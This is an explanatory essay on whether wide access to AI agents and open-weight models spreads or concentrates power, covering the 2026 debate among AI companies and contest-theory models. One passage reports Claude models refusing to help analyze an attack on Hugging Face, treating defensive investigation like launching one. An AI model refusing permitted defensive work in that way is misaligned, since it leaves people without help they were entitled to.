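# Does decentralized access to AI agents reduce or raise power concentration?

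## What decentralized access and power concentration mean

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software, tools and computing power so that it can carry out multi-step tasks for a user. People and organizations can rent agents from the companies that develop the models, or download a model that its developer has published and run it themselves. Decentralized access means that many independent people and groups can use capable agents without one provider's permission. Power concentration is a rise in the share of economic, political or coercive control that a few actors hold. Some people who study AI expect wide access to reduce power concentration by giving citizens and small groups abilities that only large organizations used to have. Others expect it to raise power concentration because organized, well-funded actors will get more out of the same tools.

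As of late 2026, agents do best at coding, mathematics and other work whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, found that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. Agents are weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Benchmarks may also overstate agents' abilities. METR grades tasks by how long people need for them, and Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times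 what OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times what Google sees.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model on its own keeps no memory between calls; it answers a prompt and then stops. The harness is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a working loop. Developers often write this as agent = model + harness, a formula that *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) credits to an engineer named Trivedy.

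The harness passes the user's request to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. If the model's output contains a tool request in a set format, the harness carries it out. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of a literature search. The model's output names the search tool and the search terms, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text from which the model produces its next output. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the harness ends it.

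Chatbots and agents differ by degree, so anyone counting agents has to choose a cutoff. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a system only if it could do most of a task with little supervision, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer as well as converse, and handle loosely specified requests.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, explains that a better harness can improve an agent's performance without any change to the model. Two people who download the same model may therefore end up with very different agents, and whoever can pay engineers will probably have the better one.

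An agent also needs compute, meaning the chips and electricity that run the model, and it uses some on every turn of the loop. It also needs access to the services it acts through. An agent that buys train tickets, for example, needs an account with the railway and a means of payment. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes cloud companies, software platforms and financial institutions as gatekeepers for this reason. Staufer and colleagues record that Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A user who owned every other part of an agent could face the same obstacle.

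A person who has a model still needs other parts to have a working agent, as Sharp and colleagues note before asking how good people's agents are and how many each person can run. Control over those parts can be split, as the products on sale at the end of 2025 show. Of the thirty widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 23 were fully closed. The other seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had a public harness or framework. Anyone may copy the Codex harness, but OpenAI still controls the GPT models it was built to run. Nearly all thirty agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a price rise or an outage at one developer could affect many products at once.

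### Hosted accounts, open weights and open source

Most people use agents through a hosted account. The provider runs the model on its own machines, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Users need no special hardware and little technical skill, but they depend heavily on the provider. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider can block a user at any time and change the model behind an API without notice.

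Another drawback of closed models is the loss of privacy. Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, argued in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026) that AI companies can read what users type and that governments can then ask the companies for it. Closed models also tend to require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out billions of people.

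The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine what it does. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download, change and run. Users can then work in private, keep the same version for years and adapt the model to their own data. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so a developer cannot later close a model it has opened, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes. *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by an employee of the AI company Reflection, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open-weight model to owning.

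That comparison is a little too favorable to open models. The largest ones need expensive machines. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model of the time, cost $200,000 or more in early 2025. Small models can run on a phone, but Gladstein concedes in the Journal of Democracy that these are too weak for the agents activists need. Users who need a stronger model but can't afford the machines can rent them from a cloud company or pay a host to run the model. Either business can cut them off, as the developer of a closed model could, but they can take the same weights to a competitor.

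Developers keep some influence too. They can attach a licence that restricts commercial use, or stop publishing weights. Old copies still work, but they fall further behind the most capable models over time. A state might also try to ban open weights. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, examines what such a ban would look like and whether a government could implement it.

Open source means more than open weights, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which sets the best-known standard, defines an open-source AI system as one that people may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. Even this definition does not require developers to release all their training data. "Sufficiently detailed information" about the data is enough, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*.

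The fullest form of open source includes the weights, training data and training code, so that an outsider with enough compute could rebuild the model. Few developers release all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for, although a public consortium in Switzerland did release the weights, data and code of a national model. The data and code affect power concentration mostly by reducing dependence on the developer's next release. A group with only the weights has a finished product, but if it also has the data and code, it can continue developing the model after the original developer loses interest, provided somebody pays for the training.

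### Whose power, and over whom

People debating open models often mix up three balances of power: among AI developers, between firms and their customers or workers, and between states and citizens.

One worry is that a handful of AI developers will control the technology because nobody else can afford to train a large model from scratch. CSET argues that open weights help because universities and small firms can do research and build products without depending on a closed model. But these smaller groups may rely on whatever the large companies choose to publish, which could entrench those companies. Smith and colleagues see something similar in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Although its code is open, its owners can still use their control of the platform to shape the designs and working methods that other developers treat as standard.

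Agents could help either firms or the people who deal with them. Sharp and colleagues expect that companies could use agents to manipulate customers at a scale no human sales force can match, and that customers could use their own agents to compare prices, spot deceptive offers and negotiate. If agents come to manage whole business processes, a larger share of national income may go to the owners of capital and less to workers. Cheap agents might also let a start-up do work that once required a large staff, which would help the start-up but have an uncertain effect on workers.

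Gladstein's Journal of Democracy essay is about the balance of power between states and citizens. It describes authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance and censorship while activists use it to plan protests and build tools for the families of prisoners. AI can also shift influence in less visible ways. Sharp and colleagues suggest that well-resourced groups could use many agents to flood public consultations, but also that grassroots groups could use agents to draft policy proposals and poorer citizens could use them to get through the paperwork for benefits they are owed.

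These balances need not move together. If a company publishes a strong model to hurt a rival that sells a closed one, control among developers becomes less concentrated. But employers may use the free model to replace staff, and a police force may use it to sift the messages of dissidents who are themselves using it to organize. Evidence that open models weaken the leading AI companies therefore does not show whether they help the police or the dissidents more.

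### Absolute and relative power

Absolute power here means what an actor can do, and relative power means what it can achieve against rivals. A tool can increase everyone's absolute power and still make relative power more unequal.

Suppose a company wants to build a warehouse, a residents' group opposes it, and the town's planning office accepts written evidence from both. Without agents, the residents can research and write two reports a month, and the company can produce ten. Both sides then get access to the same agent. The residents can afford to run it for a few hours a week and produce twenty reports a month. The company runs many copies at once and produces five hundred. The residents produce ten times as many reports as before, but their share of the reports has fallen from about 17% to about 4%.

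Whether the residents have lost power depends on how the planning office works. If officials are swayed by volume, or have no time to find the residents' reports among the others, the residents are worse off than before. If officials read one summary from each side, the company's extra reports add very little, while the residents may now have a professional submission instead of an amateur one. And a single report that finds a real flaw in the drainage plan could stop the project, however many reports the company sends. Power should therefore be judged by who gets their way, since output is a poor measure of it.

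### Two claims and the evidence for them

The dispersal claim is that the strongest actors' share of control will fall when more independent people and groups can use capable agents without one provider's permission. Giandana Gigena (2026) takes a similar view in *Openness in AI development*, an article for the digital-rights group Access Now, arguing that openness can give people more agency over AI. The concentration claim is that organized, well-funded actors will gain more than others from the same wider access, so their share of control will rise. Each claim could be right about some balances of power and wrong about others.

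Both claims also need a baseline, and I suspect a fair amount of the disagreement comes from leaving it out.

One can compare a world of widely available agents with the world before agents existed, or with a world in which a few companies or governments decide who may use them. Someone can consistently think that agents make power more unequal than it was in 2020 and that restricting access would make it more unequal still. The comparison with restricted access is the one that matters for deciding whether to permit open weights.

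Stated this way, both claims can be tested, though no single kind of evidence can decide between them. The dispersal claim would be less plausible if the largest firms, political parties or security services kept increasing their share of control where open models had spread most, and did so faster than where access was narrow. The concentration claim would be less plausible if the weaker side in disputes began to win more often after both sides had adopted agents.

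| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | The conditions under which a shared tool widens or narrows a gap | Results depend on assumptions about the contest |
| History of printing, encryption and the internet | Who gained over decades as an earlier technology spread | A printing press could not carry out tasks by itself |
| Data on open models | Who publishes them, how good they are and who can afford to run them | Download counts do not reveal what people achieve with a model |
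| Experiments | Whether agents help weaker or stronger users more when other things are equal | Most tasks are short, and institutions are absent |
| Records of agents in use | What courts, campaigns, criminals and states have done with agents | Secret uses stay hidden, and nobody can observe the same events under different access |

Sharp and colleagues propose three useful and fairly direct measurements: how many agents people use by income and region, how free and premium agents perform on the same tasks, and how agents of different quality fare against each other in controlled negotiations. They say that many of the technologies likely to drive this kind of inequality, including automated negotiation, are still largely unmeasured.

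## The dispute over open models and power in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the performance of the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). One option was to sanction Chinese developers over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. American technology companies then began arguing publicly about whether open weights distribute power more widely or only change who holds it.

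### The letter of 24 July

The argument began with Microsoft's open letter to policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five companies and organizations signed it at first, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). The signatories ask the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

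The signatories' first argument about power is that if many organizations can adapt and deploy a strong model, developers have to compete harder, and so do sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They say this competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands." They add that customers get more control and can leave a supplier without losing what they have built.

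The signatories add that relying on a few closed models leaves a country with single points of failure. Someone could breach one of these models, or it could go wrong in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas anyone can examine open weights. This argument is weaker if most users download the same open model, because a flaw in its weights would be on thousands of machines, and nobody could fix them all at once.

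The competition argument holds only if savings on models reach the many organizations that use them, and the signatories offer no data showing that they do. Cheap models could instead enrich whoever sells the other things an agent needs.

Among the signatories, Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for running open models. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that Nvidia can offer strong open models cheaply because its main goal is to sell more chips. Signatories such as DoorDash, Uber and Spotify mostly buy AI rather than sell it, and would like to pay less for it.

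Google and OpenAI also signed, although both sell closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic, the one frontier developer that declined to sign, as alone in defending a business model that all three companies still depend on. The two signatures are only weak evidence that the case for open weights goes beyond self-interest, because signing did not commit either company to publish its best model.

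### Amodei's reply and Anthropic's interest

On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He accepted much of the letter, agreeing that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases."

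Amodei worries most about power concentrating in authoritarian states. Such a government might build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people, and it could do so without publishing the weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not prevent that. He would rather keep powerful chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

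Amodei's case for chip controls depends on compute being hard to replace. He holds that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips. But he concedes that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, the value of the controls depends on how much a lead of a few months matters.

The testing proposal could restrict open models more than it seems to. When a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters, monitor customers or withdraw the model later if problems appear. The developer of an open model loses those options on the day of release, as Amodei points out. If regulators set one standard for both, strong open models may fail more often, and for them a failed test would amount to a ban. Amodei does allow that open models could pass, since he mentions research into training methods that might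 make open weights safer and wants to use tests to determine how risky they are.

Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake because it sells access to closed models, largely to businesses, and loses income when a customer moves to an open one. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential."

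Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Curbs on distillation would also protect them, because a rival that trains on Claude's outputs gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's research without paying for it. Commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check both a closed developer's claim that open models do little to spread power and a chip company's claim that they do a lot.

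### Scaling laws and the owners of compute

In August, Amodei went further, writing on X that AI is "structurally" a technology that tends to concentrate power. He attributed this to scaling laws rather than to regulation. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves as its developer puts more resources into building it (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

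Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss of each, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next piece of a text. When developers divide their compute well between a larger model and more training, the loss follows a smooth curve:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

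Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of only 11%. Another 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again. If the first model cost $10 million to train and the price of compute stayed the same, the second would cost $100 million and the third $1 billion. Later researchers revised the numbers, but the general shape of the relationship has held.

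Very few organizations can pay for the third model, which concentrates power. Open weights spare others that cost, but whoever has the most chips can still run the most copies. Amodei wrote that open weights therefore "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips," meaning roughly the leading developers and perhaps the hardware companies. He wrote that open weights help to some extent but are nowhere near a sufficient solution. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, overstated his position when it summarized his answer to whether open models spread power as a flat no.

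Scaling laws alone do not establish the conclusion. The same curve can be read as good news for smaller developers, since a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute has a loss only about 12% higher. The importance of that gap depends on the task. A slight advantage could decide the outcome if two agents are racing to find the same software flaw, but it would hardly matter for answering customers' emails. Kaplan and colleagues related compute to prediction error, but nobody has a similar curve relating prediction error to market share or political influence.

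Some people doubt that the frontier will narrow to one or two developers. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly, a market that one producer can supply more cheaply than several. Amodei does not predict a single winner either, and his claim about chips could hold with five leading developers as easily as with one.

### Concentrate AI or spread it

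Amodei was answering Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm, Atreides Management, had signed the July letter. On a podcast, Baker had repeated a story that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn reports that Anthropic called the story "complete and utter nonsense."

In the exchange that followed, Baker said that if AI may be dangerous, society can either use regulation to concentrate it among a few chosen companies and politicians or distribute it widely. He granted that both sides have reasonable arguments. According to the Chinese translation of his post by 瓦砾村夫 (2026), in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, he preferred having as many AIs as possible, to raise the odds that one of them would share his values. He also agreed with Mark Zuckerberg that trusting absolute power to be benevolent has not worked out well.

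Baker's preferred option works only if the many AIs can hold one another in check, which they might if their owners had similar resources. If one owner can run a million agents and the next largest a thousand, power could still be badly unbalanced in a world with many different AIs.

David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI and co-hosts the podcast, took Baker's side and accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Sacks expects rules so demanding that only Anthropic could easily comply. He also predicted that an agency for testing models would create long queues and hold the United States back in its competition with China.

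Amodei called Baker's dilemma a false choice, arguing that fair institutions can restrain powerful companies without making anyone else as powerful. He compared them to courts, which may seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice. He pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, as evidence of good faith. He also favors stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones, which would slow the leaders and help their challengers.

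That answers the charge of capture only in part. A rule that spares small companies today can still give the leading ones a say in how it develops. In Pacing the Frontier, a letter of 28 July, employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing frontier AI. Scott objects that the few companies building these systems could become indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Eran Shir, an Israeli entrepreneur, made a similar complaint in the exchange that 瓦砾村夫 translated. He said he would take Amodei's case much more seriously if Anthropic let a public commission decide what happens to its models.

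Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, has a different reason for wanting open models. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. Every model has biases, as every newspaper does, so he thinks people need a wide choice of assistants built on an open foundation. Without it, "Democracy is in big trouble," he said at the VivaTech fair in Paris, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. At the same event, he compared efforts to restrict AI to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," TechCentral.ie reported. He made the printing press comparison again in his August response to Amodei.

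His argument can hold even if a few companies own most of the chips. A hundred groups could adapt one open model to their own languages and values, rent chips to run it, and give the public a hundred assistants to choose from. The argument would fail if the chip owners refused to host some of those assistants, or if most people stayed with whichever one came with their phone. It also leaves Amodei's point about economic and military power largely unanswered, because the number of agents an actor can run may matter more for that kind of power than the variety of assistants available.

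By November the dispute had become personal. Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers to get open models outlawed and stay in control, and called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism." Amodei's July statement contradicts the claim that he wants a ban. It is fairer to ask whether mandatory tests would have an effect similar to a ban.

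### Who will pay for open models

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has worked in the White House, argues that governments will end up providing open models. His argument depends on the claim that no private business can last while giving away a product that is so expensive to develop. Once anyone may host the weights, competitors can sell the model for little more than it costs to run, and its developer may never recover the cost of training. If training keeps getting more expensive, private developers will drop out and only governments will be left to pay for it. Governments could then choose what kind of model to fund and when to stop.

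Companies have some reasons to keep funding open models. Open models can help Nvidia sell chips, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists other ways to earn money, including adapting models for particular customers, hosting them and selling agents. Brookings concedes that venture capital investment in open developers is far smaller than in OpenAI and Anthropic. These businesses might earn enough to fund models slightly behind the frontier, but not frontier models.

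Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that people, institutions and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency or some safety to protect individual freedom. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on his blog Windows on Theory, he accepts the scaling laws but denies that they determine social or economic outcomes, including who ends up in control. He worries that concentration could be the "default path," and he rejects the idea that only the government and a few developers should have advanced AI.

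Barak's model for decentralizing AI is the personal computer. In the 1960s, companies such as IBM made huge computers, and hobbyists who wanted to decentralize computing helped to create small, cheap ones. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because computers spread widely after they shrank, while AI systems are getting bigger. His hope for AI rests much more on political choices, and he does not specify which laws or institutions would be enough.

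Critics of large technology companies were already making a version of the argument about compute in 2023. In *Open (For Business)*, published that year, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that "open" AI can entrench large firms, because those firms keep the chips, the data and much of the skilled labor after publishing a model, and outsiders who build on the model may improve the publisher's products for free. The critique is now partly out of date, though its point about chips has held up better. In 2023 American companies, Meta above all, released the best-known open models, but by July 2026 China dominated the category, as Axios notes.

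Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, argued that the answer depends on policy and on how the market develops. Large companies might always have the best models, they wrote, but smaller organizations could still compete if theirs were good enough for most purposes. They wanted governments to consider funding open datasets and public computing. One of their examples was BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together and trained for 117 days on a French public supercomputer, with a grant worth about €3 million.

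Public money paid for BLOOM's computing while a large group of researchers did the work, which suggests that a state can provide a model without controlling it. But BLOOM was a small project even for its time. Slater and Masiello put the reported cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, and a government spending that much might want more say over the result.

### The facts on which the sides differ

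Much of the dispute depends on which resource is scarce. If the world is short of good, affordable models, publishing weights removes the shortage, and the July signatories are largely right. If it is short of chips and electricity, free models increase demand for things that a few companies own, which supports Amodei's position. The answer may differ between users, since a small firm that wants one agent to do its bookkeeping mainly needs a cheap model, while a government that wants a million agents mainly needs chips. Open weights could then help the firm a great deal but do little to narrow the gap between them.

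The sides also disagree about whether defenders gain as much from open models as attackers do. The Microsoft letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. Brookings cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Claude models refused to help with much of the investigation because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model. The case shows a drawback of closed models, though attackers can download the same open ones. Amodei, by contrast, fears that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponize a biological virus that would take years to defend against.

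Both could be right, since a software company can release a patch in a day, but vaccinating a country takes much longer. The answer matters for power concentration because a government that blames open models for a serious attack would probably try to take control of them.

How people weigh these risks depends partly on how fast they expect AI to advance. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) observes that those who expect something as large as the industrial revolution naturally want everyone to share in it. Others think superintelligent AI could be less than three years away, and some of them conclude that the most careful developers should build it first. That plan makes Vitalik very uncomfortable.

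It is harder to judge whether institutions can restrain leading firms, because most of the institutions that Amodei has in mind do not exist yet. One episode suggests that a government can. In the summer of 2026 the White House raised a security vulnerability with Anthropic, which disputed how serious it was. Export controls then forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reports. But this was a dispute between the White House and one company, far from the impartial process that Amodei compares to a court. It also affected people who had no part in it. Kahn notes that it helped prompt a British government review of how losing access to the top American models would affect the country's economy and security. Anyone running a downloaded open model on their own machines could have kept working.

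## What theory predicts when both sides get the same tool

Open weights can give a citizens' group the same model as the firm it opposes in a planning dispute. Economists model such disputes as contests, in which two sides spend effort on a prize they both want and a formula describes how effort turns into success. Most of this theory is older than AI agents, and it can't forecast the result of a particular dispute, but it shows what an agent would have to change for the weaker side to gain relative power.

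### The contest success function

The formula is known as a contest success function. Its most common form, for two sides, is:

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here x is the first side's effort, y is the second side's, and p is the first side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize if the sides can divide it. Effort may be money, staff hours or anything else that helps a side win. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) applies the idea to lawsuits, election campaigns and strikes as well as battles.

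The exponent r measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. When r is close to zero, each side has a nearly even chance of winning, however much effort either makes. When r is very large, the side that makes slightly more effort almost always wins. If both sides make the same effort, each has an even chance at any value of r.

Suppose a citizens' group with 1 unit of effort faces a firm with 9, and r is 1. The group's share is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Both sides then get the same agent, which could change the contest in several ways.

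| Effect of the agent | Group's effort | Firm's effort | r | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Triples both efforts | 3 | 27 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Adds 3 units to each | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Raises r to 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.012 |
| Lowers r to 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Adds 3 units to each and raises r to 2 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0.10 |

Tripling both efforts leaves each side's chance of success unchanged, because success in this formula depends only on the ratio of the two efforts (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007, *Economics of Conflict*). An agent has this effect if it speeds up work that people already do. The group's one volunteer and each of the firm's nine lawyers then write three letters in the time that one used to take. The residents in the earlier warehouse example did worse because the agent multiplied the company's output by more than theirs.

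Adding 3 units to each side raises the group's share to 4/16, or 0.25. Larger additions bring the sides closer to equality. With 30 extra units each, the group's share is 31/70, or 0.44. An agent has this effect when it supplies something the firm already had and the group lacked, such as a competent reading of planning law. Giving everybody the same free allowance of agent time would also have this effect.

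Raising r to 2 cuts the group's share to 1/82, or about 0.012, even though neither side works harder. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a proof that a higher r means less noise in choosing the winner. Agents would therefore raise r wherever they remove luck and human error from a contest. Two agents bidding in an auction don't miss the deadline or bid in anger, so the side with more money wins more reliably. A race to find a software flaw may be similar.

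Agents could also lower r. An official who receives thousands of similar machine-written letters might decide almost at random, which would help the weaker side but probably lead to worse decisions for the town. At r = 0.5, the group's share is 0.25, the same as if each side had gained 3 units.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most troubling for the dispersal claim. Help for the group improves the ratio of efforts from 1:9 to 1:3, but the contest also becomes more decisive, so the group's share is again 0.10. Its members might feel much more capable yet be no more likely to stop the warehouse.

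### When the gap matters more than the ratio

These results depend on the formula. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, and k sets how much each unit of difference counts. If k is about 0.275, a group with 1 unit against a firm's 9 again has a share of 0.10. Adding 3 units to each side leaves the shares unchanged because the gap is still 8. Doubling both efforts, to 2 and 18, widens the gap to 16 and cuts the group's share to about 0.012. A tool that doubles everyone's effort therefore hurts the group under this formula, though it has no effect on the group's share under the first.

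Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio formula suits contests with full information and nowhere to hide. The difference formula suits contests where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the difference formula, even a side that makes no effort keeps some share, because finding and seizing everything would take the winner too much effort.

Many ordinary disputes have refuges of this kind. A landlord might not pursue a tenant over a small unpaid bill because it would take a day's work. An agent could pursue every small bill at little cost. Cheap agents may therefore remove a protection that weaker parties had without needing to organize or spend anything.

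Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions in 2007, so the numbers above are not forecasts. They also describe a version that gives the two sides' efforts different weights, for example to represent a defender's advantage. Laws can have a similar effect. If a burden of proof on the firm made each unit of the group's effort count nine times as much as the firm's, the group's 1 unit would match the firm's 9. A town worried about agents could therefore change its rules of evidence without restricting anyone's access to a model.

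### Why the poorer side sometimes gains

In these examples each side's effort is fixed, but real opponents choose how hard to fight. Poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, a result Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. The poorer side has more reason to fight hard, so it puts a larger share of its resources into the conflict (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008).

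Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out a model in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over their combined output. Suppose the group has 40 units, the firm has 100, both are equally productive, and r is 1. In equilibrium, each side puts 35 units into fighting, which is 88% of the group's resources and 35% of the firm's. The remaining 70 units go into production, and each side ends up with half the output.

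This complete levelling occurs at r = 1 only if the poorer side has more than a third of the richer side's resources. In the same model, a group with 1 unit facing a firm with 9 puts everything it has into the fight, and the firm responds with about 2.2 units. The group then gets about 32% of what the firm produces, although it started with only 10% of the resources.

The firm holds back because fighting takes resources away from its business. Agents could weaken that restraint, since a firm that can contest a planning appeal for a few dollars of compute gives up hardly any production. They could also strengthen it by making the firm's ordinary work more profitable, because the firm would then give up more profit for each unit of resources it diverted to fighting. In the model, a more productive side fights less. The result also depends on r, which measures how decisive conflict is. Durham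 and colleagues find that the richer side improves its relative position only when r is high enough. This is another reason to worry about agents that make contests more decisive by taking luck out of them.

In *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, Papazyan (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion for the weaker side. In the model, players compete over generations, accumulating power and passing it on. Closely matched rivals push each other to keep up, which can maintain equality in small societies. But a player who falls far behind has less reason to try to catch up. In large enough societies, equality becomes unstable and power ends up with one or a few players.

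In Papazyan's model, adding rivals eventually makes a balance harder to keep, which casts doubt on Gavin Baker's hope that a great many AIs would hold one another in check. But the model covers only unrestrained competition, so courts, taxes or competition law could change the result, as Amodei hoped fair institutions would.

### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research lab in India, reached a pessimistic view by watching technology projects in poor communities. In *Geek Heresy* (2015), he argues that technology amplifies people's existing abilities and intentions but cannot replace missing ones. A computer may help a well-run school but do little for a badly run one.

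In one of Toyama's thought experiments, the reader and a poor farmer each get an email account and try to raise money for charity. The reader will probably raise more, thanks to a better education and richer friends. Toyama argues that technology can widen gaps because people differ in their access to it, in their capacity to use it, and in what they want to use it for. Giving everyone the same technology addresses only the difference in access.

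Amplification is like multiplying both sides' efforts in the contest. If an agent triples the efforts of the group and the firm, the gap between them grows from 8 units to 24, but the ratio stays at 1:9. Amplification by itself therefore concentrates power only in contests where the outcome depends on the gap. It also concentrates power in contests that depend on the ratio if more capable users get a larger multiplier, as Toyama's second reason implies they do.

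Agents may be a partial exception, because an agent supplies some of the capacity that its user lacks. The farmer could ask one to write the appeal and find likely donors, though it couldn't provide rich friends. Sharp and colleagues note that people can instruct agents in ordinary language, and that ChatGPT spread in low- and middle-income countries far faster than earlier, more technical AI tools. But they add that users still need to know their field and how to use an agent strategically.

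### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues call the resulting differences in power and outcomes "agentic inequality" and divide its sources into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a person can use even one agent. The agent must be legal and sold where they live, and they must be able to afford it and use it in a language they know.

An agent's quality covers its knowledge and reasoning, speed and reliability, the tools it can use, and its disposition. An aggressive agent might do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most for inequality, because reasoning determines which difficult tasks an agent can do and tools determine whether it can act on its conclusions.

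Some researchers argue that the number of agents a person or organization can run sets agents apart from earlier technologies, because running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. Open weights can give both sides the same model and still leave them unequal in how many agents they run and the work each agent does.

One reason is that paying for more inference gets better work out of the same weights. A user can let the model produce more intermediate reasoning before it answers, or run several copies on different parts of a task. The user can also have the model attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

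1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a group can afford 10 attempts to find a flaw in a company's safety report, and the company can afford 100 attempts to find a flaw in the group's report. If each attempt has a 5% chance, the group succeeds 40% of the time and the company more than 99% of the time. If each attempt has a 50% chance, both almost always succeed. The company's extra money is a large advantage on hard tasks but almost no advantage on easy ones. Better models would therefore shrink the company's advantage on any given task, though the company could move to harder tasks.

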